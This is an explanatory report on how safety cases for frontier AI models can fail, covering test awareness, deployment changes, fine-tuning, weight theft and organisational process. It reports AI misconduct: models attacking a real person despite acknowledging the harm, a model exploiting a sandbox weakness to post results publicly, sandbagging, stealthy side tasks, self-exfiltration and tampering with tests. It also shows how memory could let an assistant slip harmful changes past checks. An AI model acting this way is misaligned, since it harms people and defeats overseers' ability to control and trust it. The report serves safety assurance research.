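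To find out why this had happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, resumed the task in a simulation and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 mostly acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. A tester who only questioned these models would have formed far too favourable an impression of them.

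Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, was the exception and did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

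Awareness of being tested can therefore distort a result in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its conduct, or worse if it thinks its victims are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take misconduct seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, because some models also say this in real use.

These findings are about how models behave, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily fail it on purpose. But a model can't sandbag strategically unless it suspects a test, and developers can no longer assume that their models won't suspect one. That makes it harder to defend a value of *s* close to zero in the table above. For a similar reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the resumed-task experiments. Its awareness of being in a simulation was too high for them to trust the results.

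## Does the deployment stay as the case describes it?

Even if a developer has ruled out sandbagging and knows exactly what its model can do, its safety case holds only for a particular setting. The harm a system can do depends on who uses it and what it can access.

The cake example shows two ways this can go wrong. If the baker had written only that the cake was "for guests", the setting would have been unspecified, and nobody could have checked the case, because guests can have all sorts of allergies. The baker instead named Anna, who is allergic only to nuts, but assumed that the setting would not change. If the host then invites Ben, who is allergic to eggs, he can't safely eat the cake, even though the cake is the same and every line of the baker's table is still true.

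### What is "deployment Y"?

The top-level claim in Google DeepMind's diagram is about "AI model X in deployment Y". A template needs such placeholders, but a case for a real model has to fill them in. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* knew that X was Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had to guess most of Y. They inferred that employees would use the model because DeepMind's paper discusses sabotage of AI research, but they didn't know whether that meant employees across Google or only at Google DeepMind. They also could not tell which tools and internal systems the model could use, whether it would act alone or ask for permission, how many copies would run at once, or who would oversee them.

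How a model is deployed affects how much evidence its safety case needs. Car engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how exposed people are to it, and how well anyone could control it. When the reviewers applied these factors to Google DeepMind's case, they found that exposure depended on what "internal deployment" meant. Exposure could be high if the model was used to work on products such as Android and Chrome, which by the reviewers' count have 3.8 billion users each. A few tests might be enough for a trial with twenty researchers, but not for work on products with that many users.

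Even under the narrower meaning, in which only Google DeepMind's staff use the model, it might reach the rest of Google, because barriers within a company can be weaker than those between the company and the internet. The reviewers also found no clear statement of whether Google DeepMind assumed that an internal deployment could not affect the outside world.

The reviewers accept that Google DeepMind's simple description of the deployment is understandable, because the details of the setting matter much less if a model lacks the abilities needed for scheming wherever it runs. But this holds only if the setting can't add to those abilities. A company also has good reasons not to publish details of its permissions and monitors. The reviewers recommend that the developer disclose that such information exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders where possible.

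### The eleven components

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary. The parts of the world inside it, usually those the designer controls, count as the system, and everything else is the environment. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks it can't control. The engineers then specify the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which they claim it is safe. For a driverless taxi, these might be the streets of one city in daylight and without snow.

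The reviewers read Google DeepMind's argument as being about a language model and the humans who oversee it. They model the system more broadly, with eleven components. The table lists these components, with invented examples of how each could change after a company has approved the system.

| Component | What it does | Possible change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sets the task | Tells the agent what to do | Sales staff start using an agent meant for programmers |
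| Reviewer | Approves the agent's work | A team that does not know the code takes over |
| Scaffold | Lets the model work in several steps | Tasks grow from ten minutes to three days |
| Prompt and context assembly | Selects the information the model sees | The software starts adding company emails |
| Memory | Keeps information between sessions | The company switches it on |
| Language model | Interprets the input and decides what to do | A new version replaces the old one |
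| Access control | Limits what the agent can read or change | An engineer grants wider access to finish an urgent job |
| Tool gateway | Runs code and connects to other programs | The company adds a web browser |
| Safety monitors | Look for suspicious actions | Staff make them less sensitive to reduce false alarms |
| Logging | Records what the agent does | A new tool leaves no records |
| Escalation and incident response | Alerts people who can stop the agent | The agent starts working at night, when nobody is on call |

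The reviewers' complaint that Google DeepMind tested only the language model is a little harsh, since the awareness tests give the model a computer to work on. But at Google, the model would have a different computer, memory and permissions. The test scores could be the same before and after ten of these eleven changes.

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues had already proposed a way to deal with this. They suggested dividing the deployed system into subsystems, such as an agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer would first ask whether any subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then whether several could do so by interacting. Google DeepMind tested part of one subsystem, but some of the routes to harm that the reviewers described depend on how subsystems interact.

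### How a memory can supply awareness

The reviewers distinguish two sources of situational awareness. A model may have learned in training how companies test and deploy AI. It can also pick up facts about its own deployment while people use it, from its instructions, its memory, the documents it reads and the output of its tools. A company can therefore increase the system's awareness without changing the model.

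Suppose that a coding assistant could get a harmful change past its company's checks if it knew three particular facts about how those checks work. Each fact comes up by chance in 2% of its sessions, independently of the others. Without a memory, the assistant has to come across all three in a single session, and the chance of that is

0.02^3 = 0.000008.

Over 200 sessions, the chance that it happens at least once is still only about 0.16%.

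The company then adds a memory that carries the assistant's notes from one session to the next. The chance that a given fact comes up at least once in 200 sessions is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98.2%,

and the chance that all three do is

0.982^3 ≈ 95%.

The agent's knowledge of its surroundings grows across interactions, though no single interaction reveals enough to set off an alarm. The model is no more capable than before, and its score on a single-session test would not change. The reviewers describe this process as the first stage of one of their risk pathways.

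To cause harm, the assistant has to know the facts, recognise that they are useful together, and act on them. The reviewers claim only that a deployment can supply part of the awareness a model needs. A memory may also help the overseers, since written notes are easier to read than a model's internal activity. But the example shows why a developer can't assume that a test result for a system without a memory still holds once a memory is added. The developer would have to repeat the tests with a memory full of realistic notes.

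This is an ordinary change for a company to make. The reviewers point out that situational awareness makes AI products more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to increase it.

### More copies, different work, new users

A change in scale can break a safety case even if every copy of the model behaves as before. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case allows a risk of one in ten million per year. Suppose that each copy of an agent has a one in ten billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With 1,000 copies, the total risk is

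1,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 1/10,000,000,

which is exactly the limit. With 100,000 copies, it is one in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit. A developer who claims to meet such a limit therefore has to specify the number of copies, and reopen the case if it grows.

The kind of work matters too. In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues state that their argument needs a deployment that tolerates some errors, because their training method is meant to make an agent mostly honest. If an agent gives one dishonest answer in every 1,000, that may waste a day of someone's time in a research project. But if the company then lets the same agent approve updates to software that runs on billions of phones, one dishonest answer could cause severe harm. The claim that the deployment tolerates errors would then be false, even though the agent is as honest as before.

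Moving a system from internal to public use changes several conditions at once. Long notes that safety engineers usually concentrate on harm from a system's intended use. That is a reasonable starting point when the users are vetted employees, but some members of the public will try to cause harm. The reviewers complain that Google DeepMind suggests extending its analysis to "real deployment" without considering how internal and external deployment differ.

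Business customers face the same gap when they make safety cases for their own systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that AI developers supply a "component safety case" for the model, which a customer could build into its own case. Developers do not currently provide these, so the team behind the fictional RobotCorp had to start from Google DeepMind's published paper, which is about a different deployment in a different company.

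Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers both internal and external use, and one of its eight risk pathways is sabotage of research at another well-funded AI developer. The report lists the claims that must hold for its assessment to apply to later models. METR's only disagreement with the list was that it omitted the claim that no major AI developer other than Anthropic uses a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic.

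METR agreed that this pathway added little risk for Opus 4.6, so the omission did not undermine the report's conclusion about that model. But a single large contract could later make the claim false without anyone thinking to revise the assessment. Anthropic can check the claim fairly easily once it is written down, because it should know who its largest customers are.

### When a model changes its own setting

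A company can decide whether to give a model a memory or sign a contract, but a model can also change its deployment setting without permission, as events at OpenAI in 2026 showed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave staff limited use of it and monitored what it did. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, but this one often kept trying. In an internal test, the model was instructed to report its results only on the company's messaging system, but the task's rules called for posting them publicly. It followed the task's rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and posted the results on a public website.

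A safety case for this model might well have described the sandbox as closed to the outside world. That description would have seemed accurate as long as models gave up quickly. But it depended on the unstated assumption that the model would not spend an hour looking for a way out, so a more persistent model could make the description false.

OpenAI also had to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety case about internal deployment would not have covered a model still at the research stage. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had noticed a similar gap and asked the company either to exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model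 learns from rewards for what it does, or to argue that behaviour emerging during it poses no risk.

OpenAI has since moved towards closing this gap. While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In October, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's systems now stop a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research job's output within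 35 seconds of an order.

The new rule makes the setting safer and easier to describe, because "no internet access" is much easier to check than "limited internet access". But the model in the sandbox was also supposed to have no outside access. The more important improvement is that OpenAI now checks the condition, and it reports that its strongest models continually test the containment. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so the total delay also depends on how quickly people or monitors notice a problem.

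### Does a general-purpose agent have a setting?

Long, a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at the University of York, doubts that the established methods will transfer easily. He argues that applying them to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, and that it isn't clear how to use the methods or whether they work.

The operational design domain is hard to define for a general-purpose agent. The makers of a driverless taxi can list roads, speeds and types of weather, but a company that sells a general-purpose agent wants customers to use it for tasks the company never thought of. Defining the domain as "any task a user can describe" excludes almost nothing, while listing a few dozen tasks leaves out most of what people will actually do. The system boundary can also move. If an agent writes a small program and schedules it to run every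 night, it is hard to say whether that program is now part of the system or part of its environment.

Personal agents, which read email, browse the web or buy things through whatever accounts their users connect, are a severe test of the idea. If such an agent works with 20 services, each of which a user can connect or not, there are

2^20 = 1,048,576

possible combinations. The developer can't test them all, and it can't treat the services separately either. An agent that can read email might come across a stranger's fraudulent instructions, but it can send the stranger money only if it also has access to a payment account.

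A developer may still be able to define the setting by limiting what the agent does instead of listing everything it might be asked to do. For example, the payment software could refuse any transfer above $50 unless the user confirms it on another device. That limit applies to every task and all million combinations, as long as none of them gives the agent a way around it. The developer then has to support a claim about only one limit, which is hard but may be possible.

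A general-purpose model can have a fairly specific deployment. RobotCorp's agent writes code in one company, where managers can list its tools and see who uses it. Describing the deployment is much harder for a personal agent with open-ended access than for a coding agent inside one firm. For harms that no simple limit prevents, such as bad advice or subtle manipulation, nobody has a good substitute for describing the situations the agent will work in.

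### Safety cases that change with the system

A developer could update the safety case as the deployment changes. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed a partly automatic way to do this, using methods from the self-driving car industry. The developer links claims in the safety case to measurements of the system in use. When a measurement crosses a threshold, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to revise the argument or restrict the system. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on the cyber inability template.

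For some of the assumptions discussed above, the links might look like this:

| Assumption about the setting | What the developer monitors | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Only research staff use the agent | The list of accounts with access | New groups wait for a new assessment |
| The agent has no memory between sessions | The settings of the scaffold | Testers repeat the awareness tests with the memory on |
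| No other major AI developer uses the model at scale | Use by the largest customers | The developer reassesses the risk of sabotage there |
| Models in training can't reach the internet | Network traffic | The training job stops |

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case also want a safety case to specify, at a minimum, which events require a new assessment, how the developer will collect evidence from actual use, and when the case stops being valid. Google DeepMind limited its case to "immediate successors" within four months. This expiry date is not linked to anything measurable, and a company can add memory, a browser and thousands of users in that time.

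OpenAI's response to the model that escaped its sandbox is an example of such updating, although the company did not present it as a safety case. It paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions instead of each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low in severity. After restoring limited access, the company saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the first several weeks.

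This is good evidence that the company fixed the problems it knew about. But the replays came from earlier failures, so they could not show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. A few weeks without a recorded incident are also weak evidence about scheming, because successful scheming leaves no record.

Updating also helps only if the first failure does little damage. OpenAI kept access limited for this reason, and its argument for starting small is persuasive when the likely failures are visible and reversible. If one failure could kill thousands of people, a developer needs a sound argument before deploying the model at all. Cârlan and colleagues make the same point about the most severe risks.

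A deployment can also change faster than its safety case can be reviewed. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took three months. A company that gave its agent a new tool every two weeks would make about six such changes in that time. It could not repeat the whole review after each one, so it would need to know in advance which changes matter. That depends on having described the setting properly. For example, software can flag that an agent has gained access to a payment system only if somebody recorded that the agent was not supposed to have it.

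The monitoring can fail or come under attack, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists attacks on the assurance infrastructure as a possible risk pathway. In its RobotCorp case, one challenge to the claim about taking the agent out of service is that products containing its code have already shipped. RobotCorp could switch off the agent the same day it discovered that its safety case no longer held, but the agent's code would still be running in robots that work next to people.

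## Does the model stay unchanged and in the developer's hands?

The results of a safety test apply to one set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A developer who relies on those results assumes that the model in use has the same or nearly the same weights, and that nobody else has a copy. Balesni and colleagues state both assumptions. Their arguments that a model is aligned depend on nobody modifying it, for example by fine-tuning, in a way that makes it more likely to scheme. Their arguments about control measures depend on the weights being "secured against tampering or theft".

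### Training after the test

Fine-tuning trains a model on more examples, adjusting its weights slightly each time so that similar answers become more likely. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can continue the training can weaken it. The misuse case by Clymer and colleagues relies on this when it compares the safeguarded assistant with a version that the developer has trained to answer every request.

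Removing the dangerous knowledge itself would be a stronger safeguard, but Clymer and colleagues cite research showing that people can get around current "unlearning" methods, which try to erase particular knowledge from a trained model.

Fine-tuning can also add harmful behaviour. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert security weaknesses into code under certain conditions. A model too weak to scheme could pass every test in a scheming inability case, and someone could then train it to carry out a person's plan. Balesni and colleagues suggest showing that nobody has poisoned the training data, that the model could do no great harm even after such training, or that control measures would catch it. The experiment shows that such an attack is possible but doesn't measure how likely it is at a real company.

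Some changes are too small to matter, so a safety case needs a rule for when a change requires a new case. The 2024 illustration by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in scaffolds and prompts, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. If the model exceeds these limits, the developer has to prepare a new case.

This rule has the merit that somebody could check it, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The illustrative model has 1 trillion weights and took 10^26 operations to train, so 10% is 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about

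6 × 10^12 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^19 operations,

which is 0.0006% of the allowance. That could be enough to change how the model responds to dangerous requests without triggering a new case.

The illustration rests on the model's inability to cause harm, so it can still hold if the model stops refusing harmful requests. It would fail if the model learned a dangerous skill from a small amount of excellent data. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater in their cyber template, because a state might have a private database of software weaknesses that the testers lack. They propose setting the capability thresholds low enough that the model would still be harmless after some improvement. This is sensible, but it requires the developer to estimate how large the improvement could be.

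### Updates that add up

Developers also update their models between major releases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that without controls on such changes, evidence for version X "provides no guarantee for version X+δ", where δ is a small change.

A good result for one version of a model doesn't guarantee the same result for a nearly identical version, but it is still evidence about it. A developer can try to extend a safety case by arguing that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this kind of comparative argument as one of its types and offers a template for systems that developers keep updating and redeploying.

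If a developer compares each version of a model only with the one before it, small differences can accumulate. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, and that each update doubles the rate. After five updates the rate is 32%. If the developer gives each version 50 attempts, the expected numbers of successes are 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With results close to these, no version would show a statistically significant difference from the previous one at the usual 5% level. The developer could approve all five updates as "no worse than the last version", although the final model succeeds 32 times as often as the first. Comparing every version with a fixed limit would avoid this.

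The misuse case does not depend on the assistant staying the same. The developer adds newly found jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking the model past its safeguards, to the training data and updates the assistant and its monitoring software every 24 hours. The assistant therefore changes about 30 times in the month that the developer has to correct a problem. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the red team attack the current version for as long as the model is in use. This is a good solution for safeguards, because a red team can find and report new weaknesses, but it would work less well for scheming, since a model might hide the change.

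### How long does a case last?

Google DeepMind's four-month limit also covers "immediate successors", which can differ from the tested model far more than an updated version does. According to the reviewers, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro explains how the company applies test results to later models. The company sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level of capability. If a model stays under it, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the dangerous level.

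An expiry date of this kind is a forecast. If the dangerous level is *m* times the model's current ability, and ability doubles every *d* months, the case lasts

*d* × log₂ *m* months.

A fourfold margin lasts eight months if ability doubles every four months, but only four months if it doubles every two. To justify its four months, Google DeepMind would have to give the size of the margin and the doubling time. It would also need a scale for measuring stealth and situational awareness.

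Balesni and colleagues suggest timing tests by general capability instead of the calendar. The developer would test again whenever the effective computing power behind its models had grown by a set amount, and would test extra models if a new design made progress faster than expected. This handles a sudden speed-up better than fixed dates do, but an ability could still appear abruptly between two tests.

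The reviewers object to the four months mainly because the developer is working to create the abilities it claims are absent in its safety case. Besides situational awareness, these include the abilities behind stealth and deception. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception requires an understanding of what other people believe, which also makes a chatbot better. The reviewers want the developer to explain in the safety case why it should remain valid despite this work.

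Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the concern is realistic. METR quotes the company's finding that the model, when told to complete suspicious side tasks during ordinary work without attracting attention, was "significantly stronger than prior models" at doing so. This ability is close to what Google DeepMind calls stealth. Anthropic found the result concerning but did not think it seriously undermined its other conclusions. The size of the increase is uncertain. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported, while METR expected that further training could raise the score.

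The published documents use quite different rules for which models they cover:

| Document | Models covered | When a new assessment is due |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's scheming case | The tested models and "immediate successors" | After four months |
| Buhl and colleagues' illustration | One model, with allowances for improvement | When the model exceeds the allowances |
| Anthropic's 2025 risk report | The models in use in summer 2025 | When the company deploys a model outside this group |
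| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 | That model and similar near-future ones | When one of the listed load-bearing claims stops being true |

The first Anthropic report, by Bowman and colleagues, has the simplest rule because it doesn't cover later models. The rule for Opus 4.6 is more useful to a company that releases models often, and it is better than a date because it includes reasons. But it also needs stronger evidence. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only "mostly" agreed that the risk would be low for the other models covered.

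METR doubted, partly because of its own measurements, that Opus 4.5's behaviour could provide reassurance about Opus 4.6. This doubt concerns the same step from one model to the next. METR rated the issue minor, and Anthropic had also tested Opus 4.6 directly. The same gap would be serious if a developer relied on similarity between models instead of new tests.

A current model might tamper with its successor. Anthropic's report considers whether Opus 4.6 could poison the training data of future models or leave hidden weaknesses in code for them to use. METR agreed that the hidden weaknesses added little risk. It mostly agreed about data poisoning too, but found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning.

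### What happens when someone copies the weights

Of the six kinds of safeguard in the misuse case, only refusal training is part of the model. The other five (identity checks, monitoring software, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and the daily fixes) depend on the developer continuing to run the service. A thief who copied the weights would get the refusals and any fixes made so far, and could then remove both with further training.

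| Argument for safety | Once someone else has the weights |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability, even without safeguards | Holds until better training or scaffolds supply the ability |
| The model could not evade the developer's oversight | Fails, because the developer no longer oversees the copy |
| Monitors and usage limits would prevent harm | Fails, because the thief does not have to use them |
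| The model would refuse or behave well | Holds only until someone trains it to behave differently |

Google DeepMind's argument about stealth belongs in the second row, because company staff would not be watching a stolen copy. The claim that the model lacks situational awareness might stay true for a while, but a thief could train the model further or tell it where it was running. The company's case covers only internal deployment, not theft. Someone deciding whether the model is safe to build would still need to know what happens if it is stolen.

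Clymer and colleagues' own simulation illustrates how much the developer's control matters. In it, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely, and the risk passes the acceptable limit three months later. The developer has time to respond because it can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month. If a thief published the weights online, the developer could do neither, and the risk would pass the limit and stay above it.

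The three-month figure comes from example settings, so the real delay could be much longer or shorter. The simulation covers novices with less than $30,000, many of whom could not afford the hardware to run a very large model. But somebody with better equipment could run the stolen model and sell access to it.

### What the sketches say about security

Clymer and colleagues include a claim that the safeguards will stay in place. They support it by citing the developer's procedures and stating, in one sentence, that no outside actor "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". They cite no evidence for that statement and do not mention theft of the weights. Their safety case depends on this assumption, since they grant that the model without its safeguards could help someone do large-scale harm.

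The cyber template makes no claim about weight security. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the subject by the research organisation RAND, but only to model risks and describe types of attacker. The omission is less serious because the template defines inability as holding "even absent any safeguards". A thief who fine-tunes the model gains little if the testers have already done so with equally good data and methods.

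One branch of the template does depend on security. The developer's plan for novel cyberattacks includes taking the system offline, which helps only if nobody else has a copy. Goemans and colleagues point this out for models with public weights, but not for stolen ones.

Balesni and colleagues explain most explicitly that a thief could run the system without its control measures, and that someone who learned enough about the developer's methods could build a similar model and do the same. They therefore want security that matches the interest of possible attackers, including states, employees and the AI systems themselves. They refer readers to the RAND study for how to achieve this, and offer no evidence that any developer has done so. That is reasonable in a sketch, but a developer using it would have to supply the evidence.

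### How secure are the weights?

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it described its security measures as protecting the weights against "non-state threat actors", which could include criminals but not governments. The measures include requiring two people to authorise certain actions, controlling which software staff can run, and limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems.

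The last measure works because the weights are so large. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1 trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. If an alarm went off whenever data left faster than 10 megabits per second, a thief who wanted to avoid it would need at least

(1.6 × 10^13 bits) ÷ (10^7 bits per second) = 1.6 million seconds,

or about 18 days. That gives the security team time to notice. It does not help against a thief who can disable the alarm or walk out with a disk.

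Anthropic acknowledged that its initial implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". In its later Frontier Safety Roadmap, it names security as an area it must "quickly and dramatically improve". Protection against non-state attackers would support a narrow claim, such as that a criminal gang is unlikely to steal the model. It would not be enough for Balesni and colleagues' control argument, which assumes that the weights are also safe from states.

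It is not clear how much protection would be enough. *The Checklist*, a forum post on what AI companies must do to succeed at safety, proposes that early transformative AI should be secure against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. A commenter objected that this would stop a state's routine attacks but not its top-priority ones, and that states would make such a valuable system a top priority.

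Suppose that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen each year, and that a theft has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The risk from theft alone is then one in a million per year, ten times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustration, however safe the model is in the developer's hands. Few security teams could show that the chance of theft by a determined state was even as low as one in 1,000.

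The model could also steal its own weights. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case describe a model that copies them to computers outside the company, where it would be beyond the internal safeguards and much harder to shut down. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 includes this among its eight risk pathways, and METR agreed that this pathway added little risk for that model. Unlike the misuse case, the report at least makes an argument about this form of theft that a reviewer can assess.

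### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run such an open-weight model, change it and pass it on, so both assumptions are false from the day of release. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers in safety-critical industries maintain a safety case until the system is taken out of service. The developer of an open-weight model can't take it out of service, because people who have already downloaded it can keep running it after the developer removes it from its own website.

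The strongest remaining argument is true inability. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight, because the developer can't take the model back if a new danger appears. Suppose better techniques double what people can get out of the same weights every year. The formula for how long a case lasts then gives one year for a twofold margin, and a case meant to last five years needs a 32-fold margin (2^5). A developer could plausibly show a margin that large for a small model, but hardly for one near the dangerous level.

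A developer might also leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This protection stays with the weights, so a thief or customer would have to supply the missing knowledge. Clymer and colleagues consider how well this works an open question, partly because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses.

The remaining argument is that the model makes society safer overall, even though people will misuse it. For example, defenders could use it to find and repair weaknesses in power grids and hospitals. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their safety case but explain how it would fit their risk calculation. In that calculation, risk depends on the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. If an open model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, better defences have to cut the average damage by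 two-thirds to cancel the increase.

This justifies publishing the weights only if the better defences come from publishing them. If the developer could give hospitals and power companies the same help through a service it monitors, they would benefit without attackers getting the weights. The argument is more persuasive when defenders need to run the model on their own computers, for instance because they can't send confidential code to another company.

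## Does the developer do what the case relies on?

Most safeguards in the sketches work only if people at the company do their jobs. In the misuse case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, staff have to update the assistant every 24 hours, ban abusive accounts and keep the monitoring software on. The cyber inability template depends on managers being willing to take a profitable system offline. Every sketch that cites test results depends on testers having run the tests correctly. The sketches therefore assume that the developer's staff are competent, follow its procedures even when that delays a product, and report incidents and act on them.

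The cake case depends on the same assumption. The baker claims to have read all six packet labels. Anna can read the labels herself, but that won't tell her whether the baker, working at midnight with two other cakes in the oven, skipped one. She would need evidence about what the baker did, such as an account from a friend who watched.

Engineers call this second kind of evidence process assurance. It concerns how people built, tested and managed a system, whereas product assurance comes from examining the system itself.

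### How aviation and nuclear power check the process

Aviation regulators ask for process assurance because no test programme lasts long enough to show that a system meets their one-in-a-billion requirement. For software, they accept DO-178C, a standard that covers how engineers plan, write and check the code. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and 26 for software whose failure would be a minor problem. Someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the 71.

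Other rules apply to whole organisations. Annex 19 to the international convention on civil aviation requires airlines to run a safety management system, with a senior manager accountable for safety and a way for staff to report hazards. British nuclear sites operate under 36 standard licence conditions, several of which concern the operator's staff and management rather than the reactor.

A good process doesn't guarantee a safe product, since a careful team can follow a plan based on a mistaken idea. This is a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, but nobody yet knows which training practices reliably produce safe models. In its September 2026 proposal, OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Process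 evidence can still show that the tests were done properly and that somebody will respond to an alarm.

### Four routes to failure

The third counter-case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is that product assurance alone can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. The reviewers describe four ways a case built only on test scores can fail, and British nuclear operators have a comparable duty for each.

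| Route to failure | Example at an AI company | Comparable duty on a British nuclear site |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Staff deploy a version that the testers never saw | Control every modification that may affect safety |
| Integrity of the test equipment | A fault in the testing software produces a wrong score | Regularly inspect, maintain and test safety equipment |
| Safety governance | Managers overrule the safety team to meet a launch date | Keep enough staff and money for safe operation, and assess any reorganisation |
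| Culture and competence | Staff misread a result, or keep quiet about a mistake | Use only qualified and experienced people for safety work, and investigate incidents |

The first route raises the problem of small updates again. The reviewers cite the example of CrowdStrike, which had validated its basic product before an update crashed millions of computers.

The second route can do great damage to an inability argument, because a broken test looks the same as an incapable model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault in the shared testing software makes a model fail all eleven situational awareness tests, whatever its ability. With the invented failure rates used earlier (90% for models without the ability and 45% for models with it), the likelihood ratio of eleven failures falls from 2,048 to

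(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9^11) ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45^11) ≈ 7.

This is almost as bad as a 5% chance of sandbagging, but much easier to fix. A tester can have a person or a simple script try to solve each task in the same software. If the script also fails, the test is faulty.

Such a check would not catch deliberate tampering. The reviewers point out that a model used inside the company may be able to alter the testing software. AI systems may also help write the monitors and logging software later used to monitor other AI systems, in which case the developer would be relying on oversight that the overseen models had helped build.

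The reviewers note that Phuong and colleagues recognised the financial incentive to reduce oversight but offered no organisational commitment to counter it. The reviewers want a governance structure that gives someone defined authority to veto a deployment. This request is fair because the argument relies on oversight continuing for as long as the company uses the model.

The reviewers' evidence about competence is weaker. They suggest that checks on staff competence should have caught the weak human baselines and pass thresholds. But Phuong and colleagues had criticised these themselves, and researchers who point out weaknesses in their own data are showing some competence. Any fault lay in drawing a stronger conclusion than the results could support.

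The reviewers call the four routes independent and argue that any one of them is enough to undermine confidence in a deployment. In practice they are likely to share causes, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that three safeguards each fail 5% of the time, and that harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is

0.05^3 = 0.0125%,

or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that in 2% of releases, managers are in such a hurry that staff neglect all three safeguards. The chance becomes

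0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 2%,

which is about 160 times higher. Better test scores would hardly change this figure, because nearly all the risk comes from the hurried releases.

### Careful development or clean test results?

Feakins and colleagues make this criticism more broadly, objecting that the sketches rely on finding nothing wrong with a finished model. An argument that started earlier in development might include the decision to remove material about weapons from the training data. Managers might also have considered, before anyone built the model, whether a design that performed better but reasoned less readably was worth the risk.

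The objection applies well to Google DeepMind's case but less well to some of the other documents. The debate sketch argues that an agent will be honest because of how its developers trained it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 also makes a claim about process, that models trained under the company's standard practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals. METR agreed with that claim, with minor reservations about the evidence.

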